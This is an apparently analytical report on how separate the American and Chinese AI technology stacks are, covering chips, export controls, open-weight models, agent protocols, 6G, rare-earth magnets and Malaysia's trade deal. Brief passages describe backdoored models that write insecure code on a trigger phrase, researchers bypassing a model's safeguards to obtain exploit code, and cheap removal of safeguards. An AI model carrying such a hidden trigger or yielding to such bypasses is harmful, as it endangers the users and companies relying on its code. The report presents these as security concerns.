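SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea make about 85% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and the American company Micron makes the rest. Since the United States banned HBM sales to China, Huawei has had to draw on limited stockpiles. Its main hope is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), which aims to mass-produce a version called HBM3 in 2026. Goujon and colleagues regard that plan as unproven.

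CXMT is doing much better in ordinary memory, where it is two to three years behind the leaders. Its share of world capacity has risen from 10% to more than 16% since 2024. The AI boom has helped it, because the three foreign companies moved production to high-bandwidth memory and the price of ordinary memory rose. CXMT can spend the extra income on catching up.

#### Foreign tools and the MATCH Act

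Foreign companies still supply about three quarters of the chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories buy. But in the seven quarters after mid-2024, the five largest foreign suppliers' sales in China fell by 3% a year, while those of the five largest Chinese suppliers grew by 36% a year. If the whole market followed those rates, Chinese companies would supply half of it in a little over three years.

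Even if Chinese toolmakers supplied half the market, China would not be independent, because one missing type of machine can stop a factory from making advanced chips. Naura, the leading Chinese toolmaker, covers almost all the steps except lithography, which prints the circuit patterns onto the silicon.

The foreign machines already in Chinese factories need spare parts and regular servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron from providing parts and servicing for export-controlled equipment. Without that support, the machines would become less reliable and eventually fail. This could do more damage than another ban on chip sales, since it would reduce China's existing production capacity.

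In August 2026 Congress was considering adding the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. In mid-November senators were still trying to make the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions, and the Associated Press described this as one of several pending proposals. Goujon and colleagues warn that China could respond by restricting tungsten, molybdenum or magnets, all of which toolmakers need.

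### Do the controls protect the American lead?

Supporters of the controls think the restrictions keep China behind. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP, said the November rule would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The best evidence for this view is the compute gap, which has widened since the controls began, although higher American spending has also contributed. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind".

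Critics reply that the controls are pushing China to build a system that the United States can't influence. Jin and colleagues looked for such a reaction by counting how often developers copied language-model projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, around major American policy announcements. Copies of projects associated with China rose by 0.143 per project per week, compared with 0.012 for American ones. After the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save compute.

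That is only an association, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, and other events happened at about the same time. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and DeepSeek released R1 in the same month as the AI Diffusion Rule. Comparing Chinese projects with American ones removes the effect of news that excited developers in both countries equally, but R1 probably excited Chinese developers more. The increase is also small, at about one extra copy per project every seven or eight weeks, and copying open models is weak evidence of whether China can make chips.

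The Chinese government had already made technological self-reliance a priority in its five-year plan for 2016 to 2020. But without the 2022 US export controls, Chinese companies would have had little reason to give up chips that worked better. According to Zhong, leading laboratories can now report problems from live services to Chinese chip designers in time for the next generation of chips.

A ban on chip sales to China creates customers for Huawei, while bans on memory and chipmaking tools limit how many chips it can make for them. Chinese data centres already struggle to meet demand, so Huawei would probably still sell most of its chips if Chinese companies bought more Nvidia H200s. For now, selling Nvidia chips to China would give Chinese laboratories more compute without much harm to Huawei. That could change once Huawei can make more chips than its customers need.

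Some opponents of the controls argue that selling chips would keep China dependent on CUDA. The January decision tested that idea, and the small number of orders so far suggests that it does not work while the Chinese government limits imports. It might have worked better before 2022, when Chinese companies had less reason to fear losing their supply.

The controls have probably preserved much of the American lead in compute while speeding up the move to Chinese chips. The November rule should provide better evidence. If rented American chips have been important to Chinese laboratories, the laboratories should fall further behind during 2027, once the licence deadline has passed and a new generation of models has finished training. If the gap stays the same, Chinese chips and more efficient methods will have replaced more American compute than most supporters of the controls expect.

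### How separate the two systems are

The answer differs between chips and their software, and between the four meanings of separation.

| Meaning of separation | Chips | Chip software |
|---|---|---|
| Different suppliers | Increasingly, but Chinese companies still use Nvidia chips and foreign tools | Partly: CUDA and CANN compete, but both work with PyTorch |
| Costly to switch | Yes, especially for large training clusters | Yes for custom kernels, less for running common models |
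| Technically incompatible | Yes for compiled programs, no for the models themselves | Kernels differ, but one program can support both chips |
| Forbidden by law | Often, under both countries' restrictions | Less often, though licence rules cover some related software |

Laws are causing most of the separation. The software has become more flexible, so a political agreement could still bring many Chinese customers back to Nvidia, at least until they stop maintaining their CUDA code. Chinese chipmakers have less flexibility with lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory because they can't yet get enough of either from domestic suppliers.

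## Do models, standards and devices still work across the divide?

Open-weight models still move easily between the two countries, and some large American companies rely on Chinese ones every day. Access to closed models is much less secure, because a developer or its government can cut it off within hours. Developers in both countries use many of the same protocols for AI agents, and engineers from both are writing a single 6G standard. American robot and drone makers depend on Chinese parts, which ties the two countries' industries together but also gives the US government a reason to separate them.

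### Why a model can cross the border

An open-weight model is a set of files. The largest hold the weights, a short one describes how the model's layers fit together, and another lists the tokens the model splits text into. A company downloads the files and runs the model with a general-purpose program such as vLLM, which loads the weights into the chips' memory and does the calculations for each request. vLLM is free and runs both Chinese and American models. It works on Nvidia chips and, with an add-on, on Huawei's.

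Nvidia has to make and ship every H200 it sells, so a government can require a licence for each one and customs officers can seize it. But when a developer in Hangzhou uploads a model, thousands of people can copy it the same day, and neither government can get the copies back.

The largest models still need scarce hardware. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a company would need ten of them just to hold the weights. Free Chinese models of this size are therefore easier to run in the United States, where companies can buy better chips, than in China.

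Developers and researchers in both countries use each other's open models. In their study of China's open AI ecosystem, Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese scientists refer to Chinese open models at similar rates, and that many Chinese developers use American ones. Developers also fine-tune the models they download, and within each size class the best of these versions often match or beat the original release, especially among small models.

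American patents are an exception: they often mention ChatGPT, Claude and Meta's LLaMA but almost never Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies avoid naming Chinese models for legal and political reasons. That is plausible, but publication delays could explain part of the gap, because the US patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after filing and few Americans had heard of DeepSeek before January 2025.

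### American companies that run on Chinese models

The most detailed evidence of commercial use comes from a joint investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China, whose Republican chairmen published their findings on 20 November 2026. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairmen also examined whether American companies have a good alternative to cheap Chinese models.

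IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. The models help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The article also reports that DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost it at least $5,000 in computing and operating expenses. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so this use would not appear in the developers' sales figures.

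Anysphere's use of a Moonshot model in Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified it. Three companies are too few to show how common such use is across American business, and the chairmen find that much of it is hard to track.

#### The security objections

The chairmen compare Chinese models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect AI models to be harder to remove because companies can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products.

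DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison with Huawei equipment. The company estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system would take six months, but said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. It can often just direct its requests to another model, whereas a carrier replacing Huawei equipment has to send workers to its radio towers. Companies that switch may keep paying more, since the chairmen find that no American open-weight model matches the Chinese ones on price and performance.

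The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. For example, a developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever it sees a particular phrase. In 2024 Anthropic researchers planted such a trigger in one of their own models and found that standard safety training did not remove it. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote insecure code more often when requests mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet, though CrowdStrike did not conclude that this was deliberate. Running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending data to China, as the committees accept, but it does not fix flaws in the model itself.

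The chairmen are also concerned about hacking. An American developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview. Users can remove such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The chairmen also point to breaches at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Stopping Airbnb from using Qwen would not solve this serious problem, because criminals could still download the same models.

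The committees found Chinese military tenders that called for DeepSeek and other models, some from the same families that American companies use. The tenders show that the models are useful to the Chinese military, but they are not evidence that anyone has tampered with the copies used in America.

#### The proposed bans and the replies

*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the chairmen's 12 recommendations. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, but they don't propose a general ban. They also want a programme to build American open-weight models and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Under these proposals, Airbnb could still use Qwen in its customer service, unless the same system also handled government contracts.

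None of the three companies immediately responded to Smalley's request for comment. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supported the chairmen and said companies would always ignore security to save money.

In September, *How the US seeks to sideline Chinese open-source AI* (Gao and Huang, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, responded to earlier warnings of this kind. It accused the United States of spreading fear and doubt, and argued that the country would mostly harm its own innovation. The newspaper has an interest in defending Chinese exports, but the chairmen's own finding that American alternatives fall short suggests that a broad ban would be expensive. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese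 ones.

### How governments can withhold models

Customers of a closed model lose access as soon as the developer stops serving it to them. This happened to users of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its release.

On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny every foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The two products share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to selected security partners. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

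Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same code, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. The company had good reason to play down the problem, but if it is right, the order took away an American model while a Chinese rival that could do the same thing remained in use.

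Anthropic added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, and the US government lifted the export controls on Fable 5 on 30 June. The model returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

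The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but it gave companies a strong reason to keep an open-weight model in reserve. Goujon and colleagues describe a backlash from industry and other governments, which worried about relying on a model that Washington could switch off.

#### China's draft export rules

The Chinese government is also considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced AI models, including open ones. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a July Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, describes meetings where commerce ministry officials discussed such limits with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. Two of Reuters' sources said the Chinese authorities were also deeply worried that the United States might use Mythos against China.

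In October China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models and agents. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), the draft would restrict transferring a Chinese model or installing it on servers abroad, but would not restrict foreigners who use one through a website or an app. The American order in June did nearly the opposite by cutting off people who were only using a model online.

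DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, have already registered to release models openly and license them abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to the state broadcaster said companies could carry on selling "as usual". If regulators became stricter, however, Airbnb might be able to use a future version of Qwen only through Alibaba's servers, and would then lose the protection it gets from running the model in the United States.

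An American company could keep using the copies of Chinese models it already has, but newer models would soon overtake them. American companies are therefore less exposed to a sudden cut-off than they were with Fable 5, but they still depend on a steady supply of new Chinese releases.

### Shared protocols for AI agents

AI agents need to connect to other software tools, such as calendars and company databases. Without a common protocol, developers would have to write a separate connection for every pair of agent and tool, so ten agents and 100 tools could need 1,000 connections. With one protocol, each agent and each tool needs only one adapter, or 110 in all.

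The most widely used protocol for connecting AI agents to outside tools is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024. The agent's software first gets a list of functions from a tool's server, with the information each one needs. The model chooses a function, the software calls it, and the server returns the result. These steps are the same whichever country the model comes from. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent all added support for MCP in 2025, and the Chinese payment service Alipay released an MCP server that lets agents handle payments through its service.

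Agents can also pass work to other agents. Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) for this in April 2025. Under A2A, each agent publishes a "card" that describes its skills and how to contact it, so other agents can find it and send it tasks. Chinese developers started an alternative, the Agent Network Protocol, which puts more emphasis on agents proving their identity without relying on a central company. The two protocols differ in detail, but both are open, and a programmer can write a bridge between them.

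The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software, now hosts MCP and A2A, which makes it harder for Anthropic or Google to deny them to Chinese users. Even if the foundation had to exclude Chinese members, anyone with a copy of the published specifications could keep using the protocols.

Sharing a protocol doesn't give an agent permission to use a service. An American agent may be able to send a payment request to Alipay but still need an account, a Chinese bank card and the company's approval. ByteDance's phone assistant had this problem within China when it struggled to get access to WeChat. Agents may end up in two separate markets even if they all use MCP, because companies and governments decide who can connect.

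### Standards for robots and 6G

China's industry ministry published a system of standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI in early 2026. It is mainly a plan for which standards to write, covering common terms and tests, computing, limbs and components, complete robots, applications, and safety and ethics. Most Chinese industrial standards are voluntary.

Common standards could make robots much cheaper. If every manufacturer used the same fittings for a knee motor, suppliers could make one motor in large numbers, and a factory could replace a broken one without going back to the original maker. A shared format for recording movements would let companies combine their training data. Foreign robot makers that buy Chinese parts might adopt the same designs for convenience, even if no international body approved them.

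For now, Chinese and American robots share much of their underlying software. The Chinese company Unitree supports ROS 2, free robotics software that American laboratories also use. Many Chinese humanoids also contain Nvidia chips. The International Organization for Standardization, to which both countries belong, is working on a safety standard for robots that have to keep their balance. A Chinese robot may still need separate tests before a company can use it in an American factory, but carmakers have dealt with similar differences in testing for decades.

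#### The contest over 6G

Goujon and colleagues expect 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, to connect far more devices with much shorter delays, which would help robots and vehicles that rely on remote computers. They describe a Chinese strategy of developing a technology at home, showing that it works and then using that success to influence international standards.

The companies competing over 6G mostly want to shape a single shared standard. Chinese, American, European and other Asian engineers are writing it together in 3GPP, the partnership that produced the 4G and 5G standards. A company whose patented method goes into the standard can charge everyone who uses that method. Huawei, for example, set a maximum royalty of $2.50 for each 5G phone. It would earn much less from a standard that only Chinese companies used.

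China has tried a separate standard before. In 2009 China Mobile launched its 3G network on TD-SCDMA, a technology developed largely in China. Phones made for other 3G networks couldn't use it, and it had almost no market abroad. Chinese companies then focused on the international 4G and 5G standards, where they gained far more influence.

Radio frequencies are a more likely source of incompatibility. In 2020 American regulators opened the band from 5,925 to 7,125 megahertz to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed devices. In 2023 China assigned the part of that band above 6,425 megahertz to 5G and 6G. Devices sold in both countries would therefore need radios that also cover other frequencies.

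Laws already separate the two countries' telecoms networks more than technology does. American regulators have refused to authorise new Huawei equipment since 2022, although it follows the same international standard as equipment from Ericsson or Nokia. The United States made sure its restrictions did not keep American engineers out of standards meetings that Huawei attends, because their absence would have given Huawei more influence.

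### Magnets, drones and mutual dependence

Humanoid robots have dozens of electric motors, and most need strong magnets to be small and light enough. The magnets contain neodymium, a rare-earth metal, and often a little dysprosium or terbium to keep them from weakening when hot. China makes around nine in ten of the world's rare-earth magnets.

In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs, the Chinese government began to require export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. That month, Elon Musk said the rules had affected production of Tesla's Optimus humanoid robot. In May, Ford stopped work at a Chicago car plant for a week because it was short of magnets.

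The controls of October 2025 went much further, adding five more rare earths and extending China's licensing to some goods made entirely abroad. Exporters would have needed case-by-case approval if the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with possible military uses. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff in response.

The two presidents met in South Korea on 30 October and agreed a truce. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026, and the United States suspended for a year its rule extending the trade blacklist to companies majority-owned by blacklisted ones. China kept the April licensing system, so it could still delay shipments of the most important magnets.

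Drones show the same dependence at a later stage of production. In October 2024 the Chinese government imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, after it sold drones to Taiwan. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone for several months. The House chairmen note that China's DJI had become a common supplier to American police departments, farmers and infrastructure companies. The US government moved to restrict new foreign-made drone models and components in December 2025.

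The two stacks remain connected because each country depends on the other. In an immediate break, American companies would lose parts they can't quickly replace, and Chinese suppliers would lose customers. The October truce suggests that both governments understood this.

But every threat to cut off supplies makes an alternative more attractive. Suppose an American factory makes 1,000 robots a month, earns $5,000 on each and pays $100 more per robot for magnets from outside China. The extra cost is $1.2 million a year. A month without magnets would cost $5 million in lost profit, so the more expensive supplier is worth using if the chance of a month-long stoppage in any given year is above 24%.

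A company can make that choice only if another supplier exists. New factories are risky because Chinese producers could cut prices and drive them out of business. In July 2025 the US Defense Department therefore bought a stake in the mining company MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price for its rare earths. China has much the same reason to replace American chips. Goujon and colleagues also warn that as China becomes the main place to assemble robots, more component suppliers will gather there while Chinese policy pushes foreign suppliers out of the Chinese market. American dependence could then grow even as the US government spends money to reduce it.

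### Are the stacks "increasingly incompatible"?

Lang, Duranton and colleagues (2026) write in *The Great Divide* that the American and Chinese stacks are "increasingly incompatible", and argue that companies inside the two countries have almost no room left to combine parts from both. The Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which published the article on 30 June, sells advice on this problem, and the article includes recommendations for chief executives who have to choose a stack. BCG therefore has a commercial reason to make the choice sound urgent, though that doesn't make the claim wrong.

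Little of the article's data measures compatibility. Its 19 indicators cover strengths such as investment, researchers, patents and electricity, and none tests whether an American part works with a Chinese one. The evidence for incompatibility is mainly examples: Apple uses Alibaba's AI in China and OpenAI's elsewhere, domestic companies dominate each country's cloud market, and programmers have to rewrite CUDA code for Huawei chips.

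This table applies the four meanings of separation to each layer.

| Layer | Different suppliers | Costly to switch | Technically incompatible | Forbidden by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Increasingly | Yes, especially for training | Compiled programs only | Often |
| Cloud | Yes | Sometimes | No | Often restricted |
| Open-weight models | Partly, with much use across the border | Usually not | No | Rarely, but both governments are considering limits |
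| Closed models | Yes | Usually not | No | China blocks American models |
| Agent protocols | Mostly shared | Little | Rarely | No |
| Mobile networks | Largely | Yes, once built | No, though some frequencies differ | US bars new Huawei equipment |
| Robots and drones | US makers use many Chinese parts | Yes | Rarely | US restricts new foreign drones |
| Rare-earth magnets | Both rely on China | Yes, with few alternatives | No | China requires licences for many |

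BCG's claim is strongest for cloud services, closed models and chips, where laws and government pressure have ruled out many combinations that would technically work. It is weakest for open-weight models, which Lang and colleagues concede may still work with either stack. But they expect each country's developers to design models for domestic chips, which would make switching more expensive over time.

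Since then, DeepSeek has put great effort into running its models on Huawei chips, as BCG expected, but its DeepInfer software also supports Nvidia chips. Airbnb and DoorDash have far more freedom to combine the two countries' technology than "almost closed" suggests. Multinational companies in China have much less freedom, so BCG's advice to plan for separate systems there seems sound.

"Increasingly separated by law" would be more accurate than "increasingly incompatible". The difference matters because governments can suspend a law in a day, as they did with Fable 5 and the October magnet controls, but can't quickly make incompatible systems work together. BCG's stronger claim of incompatibility would be more convincing if leading Chinese developers released models that ran well only on Chinese chips, or if Chinese companies replaced MCP with a protocol that foreign agents couldn't use.

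## Will other countries have to choose between American and Chinese AI?

Most countries will probably be able to keep using both American and Chinese AI. They can run Chinese models on American chips in local data centres, and some already do. They have less choice of chips, because China has few to export and the US government puts conditions on American ones. A country that wants a very large data centre therefore usually has to accept American terms.

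### What the United States offers

The American AI Exports Program began with President Trump's Executive Order 14320 in July 2025. It aims to preserve American leadership and reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries, according to the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) described the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion", and companies could not apply until April 2026.

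To take part, companies form a consortium with an American lead member and put together a package with five layers:

- chips, servers, storage, cloud services and networking
- data pipelines and labelling
- AI models
- cybersecurity
- applications for particular fields, such as health care or farming

The consortia don't need a customer yet. American officials show foreign governments and companies what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu" of approved packages, and buyers don't have to order every layer. Approved consortia may get faster reviews of export licences, help from American diplomats and referrals to government lenders. The programme does not guarantee them a licence, a loan or a sale.

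Law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) describes the American AI Exports Program as closed to Chinese companies and technologies. The rules are strictest for models. A package can't include a Chinese open-weight model even if an American company installs and maintains it. Chinese companies can't be members or subcontractors, but applicants seem able to include some Chinese equipment in the hardware layer if they disclose it.

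Many governments want AI that their own companies control, and the programme makes a limited exception for those companies. A package for France, for example, could be built around a French company's model if American officials decided this served the US national interest. That company could not fill the same role in a package for Germany.

At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally come from American manufacturing. That may be difficult while TSMC makes so many of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, but the Commerce Department can approve packages that fall short.

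Companies submitted 78 applications by the June deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). The Commerce Department named the first 33 packages on 16 November, almost two months later than its timetable implied. By then it had renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program, because the US government now says "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". No sale under the programme appears to have been publicly reported by early December. It is too soon to call that a failure, since applications for single deals, which need not cover all five layers, opened only on 30 November.

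When sales come, it will be hard to tell whether the programme caused them. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using it to approve deals that companies would have pursued anyway. The software company Salesforce leads one of the 33 consortia. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, reports that the company's technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The think tank CNAS (2025) recommended using public money for strategically important exports that the private market would not deliver.

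The US government also makes large chip agreements directly with other governments. On 23 November it agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). That figure is a limit on licences, not an order. If all 300,000 chips were as fast as Nvidia's B300, they would equal about 750,000 H100s, or roughly nine times Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site. Up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate, and up to 100,000 are for Qatar's national AI company. The agreement sets requirements for physical security, remote access and customer checks.

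### What China offers

Chinese companies mostly sell the parts of the stack separately. Developers put their models online, Huawei and ZTE sell mobile networks, and other companies sell phones, cars and robots. Huawei has about 30% of the world market for telecoms equipment, and the Shenzhen company Transsion sells around half of Africa's smartphones. The American packages exclude phones and robots and make telecoms networks optional, so the two countries' offers overlap less than talk of competing "full stacks" suggests.

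Goujon and colleagues think cheap Chinese models appeal to many countries because few control much computing power. A model that needs fewer chips is more useful to these countries than to an American company with plenty.

AI chips are the weak part of China's offer. In 2025 Huawei approached possible customers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but reportedly offered only a few thousand of its older Ascend 910B chips and had closed no deals by July. The company has little reason to push harder while Chinese data centres are short of chips.

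The use of Chinese models varies enormously between countries. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that DeepSeek had the following shares of the chatbot market:

| Country | DeepSeek's estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger | 11–14% |

DeepSeek's share was low in Europe and North America. Its share in Belarus, Cuba and Russia is poor evidence that people prefer Chinese AI, because leading American developers do not offer their services there. The African figures are more informative because people in those countries could often use American chatbots, although DeepSeek's is free and its app comes installed on some Chinese phones.

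Developers who pay by the token have moved to Chinese models much faster. Chinese open-weight models now account for about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, according to the legal and security publication Lawfare. That figure covers developers worldwide, so it doesn't show which regions are switching. Neither set of numbers includes banks or ministries that run downloaded models on their own servers, though this may be the most important kind of use for a country that wants to control its data.

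### How the United States applies pressure

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. It reasoned that Huawei had probably used American software or machines to make the chips without the required licence, so anyone who knowingly used them could also be in violation. The department soon removed the quoted phrase and warned instead that using the chips risked violating the controls. China's commerce ministry replied that companies helping to enforce the American policy might break Chinese law. A foreign data centre considering Ascend chips therefore faced possible American penalties for using them and possible Chinese penalties for refusing them on American instructions.

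The November 2026 rule on renting chips instead controls the supply of American chips. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the US government considers likely routes for smuggling. Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed, and says some of those chips may have gone to China.

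Companies with headquarters in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt in those five countries if they meet reporting requirements. This gives American cloud companies an advantage, because Microsoft can send chips to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to wait for one. The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens consequences for countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, including import restrictions and tighter limits on chips.

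A trade agreement can go further by requiring another government to change its own laws. The United States tried this with Malaysia.

### Malaysia's experience

Malaysia is one of the largest data-centre markets in Southeast Asia and has bought from both the United States and China for years. The table lists some of the main projects that companies and officials announced between 2021 and 2025.

| Layer | American or allied suppliers | Chinese suppliers |
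|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia, including in a data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL | Huawei, in a plan that an official announced and then withdrew |
| Cloud | Amazon, Google and Microsoft | Alibaba and ByteDance |
| 5G networks | Ericsson of Sweden built the first | Huawei and ZTE supply the second |

Malaysians can use American and Chinese chatbots, and YTL has developed its own model, ILMU, for Malay and other local needs.

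On 19 May 2025, six days after the American announcement about Huawei's Ascend chips, a Malaysian deputy minister said that the country would install 3,000 of them by 2026 and run a DeepSeek model on them. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later without explanation, and the trade ministry described the project as a private one. American pressure is the obvious reason, though neither government confirmed it. In July Malaysia began to require permits for exporting or transshipping American AI chips, which addressed a long-standing American complaint about smuggling.

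In October 2025 Malaysia signed a broader agreement with the United States. The text, in The American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), includes these commitments by Malaysia:

- It would align with all American unilateral export controls and ensure that Malaysian companies did not "backfill or undermine" them.
- It would cooperate, within its own laws, in restricting business with companies on American blacklists.
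- It would match certain American import restrictions on other countries, or agree a timetable for doing so.
- It would consult the United States before signing a digital trade agreement that threatened essential American interests.

Huawei has been on the main US trade blacklist since 2019, so the second commitment could have affected Malaysia's new 5G network as well as its data centres. Tengku Zafrul, the trade minister who negotiated the deal, denied that the clause on import restrictions obliged Malaysia to adopt American policies. He said Malaysia had to act only "if necessary", according to The Nation Thailand's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns*. The clause refers to a "shared" security concern, which gives Malaysia some room to disagree. But it also says Malaysia "shall" adopt an equivalent measure or agree a timetable, which is a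 stronger obligation than Zafrul described.

Malaysia received a 19% tariff instead of 25%. Its exports to the United States were worth RM200 billion in 2024, so the difference could have been up to RM12 billion (nearly $3 billion) a year. The real figure would have been lower because some goods, including semiconductors, were exempt. The Vibes' *White House* also lists business deals announced alongside the agreement, including purchases of semiconductors and aerospace components worth $150 billion.

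Under the agreement, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when applying its export controls, but it did not promise Malaysia any AI chips.

The deal never took effect. Malaysia did not ratify it, as Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* notes, and in February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down the tariffs it was based on. The new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the deal "null and void", according to The Star's *ART is ‘null and void’, Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The Malaysian government retracted this the next day and confirmed it again the day after, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. In March neither side had sent the other a formal notice of termination, so the agreement's legal status was unclear, according to RANE's *Kuala Lumpur Declares Trade Deal Null and Void* (2026). Malaysia still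 hopes to benefit from having signed. In late November Johari was contesting newly proposed American tariffs, arguing that the United States had promised a rate of 19%, Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports.

So Malaysia escaped most of what it had conceded on paper, but the November licensing rule still applies to it. I think chip licences are the stronger form of pressure because they don't require Malaysia's agreement and aren't affected by a court ruling on tariffs.

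### The case for mixed stacks

American officials often describe the market as a choice between two sides. The International Trade Administration told applicants their case would generally be stronger in markets where a buyer was choosing between technology from the United States and from a "country of concern". CNAS goes further and recommends using controls on chipmaking equipment to limit China's ability to export a full stack.

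Buyers can choose between American and Chinese technology separately for each layer of the stack, such as chips and models. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore, both close American partners, have built on Chinese models. In September 2025 researchers in Abu Dhabi released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and run on chips from the American company Cerebras. Singapore's national AI programme also used Qwen as the base for a version of SEA-LION, its model for Southeast Asian languages.

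This kind of combination can be cheap. K2 Think has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at two bytes each, so the model fits in the memory of one H200. A hospital group could run something similar on a few servers. Patients might use it on Chinese phones over a Huawei network, and their records would not have to leave the country.

The November rule does not forbid this, because it depends on who uses the computing power, not on who developed the model. A Malaysian hospital running Qwen for its own patients therefore counts as a Malaysian customer. The rules of the American export programme also do not require buyers to keep Chinese models off the hardware they buy, although a chip licence or a contract could add that condition.

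Governments also have good reasons to avoid relying on one country. The US government cut off Fable 5 for every foreign user in June, and China is considering limits on installing its models abroad. According to an article in Just Security's export controls archive, India is hedging against heavy reliance on American technology because American export policy has become less predictable.

The table shows how far a third country can mix the two stacks at each layer.

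| Layer | Can a country use both? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Rarely | American licences, legal risk and the short supply of Ascend chips |
| Cloud | Yes, from different providers | Chinese companies need licences for advanced American chips |
| Open-weight models | Yes | Possible Chinese export limits |
| Closed models | Usually | The developer or its government can end access |
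| Mobile networks | Yes | Security rules and the cost of replacing equipment |
| Phones and other devices | Yes | Security bans in some countries |
| Applications | Usually | Restrictions on sensitive government work |

Companies that want large numbers of the most advanced American chips have less freedom. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in 2024, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. Yet the UAE's mobile operators kept their Huawei networks, and K2 Think, which G42 helped to develop, was released in 2025. The UAE had to choose between American and Chinese technology in its most advanced data centres, but not in the rest of its economy.

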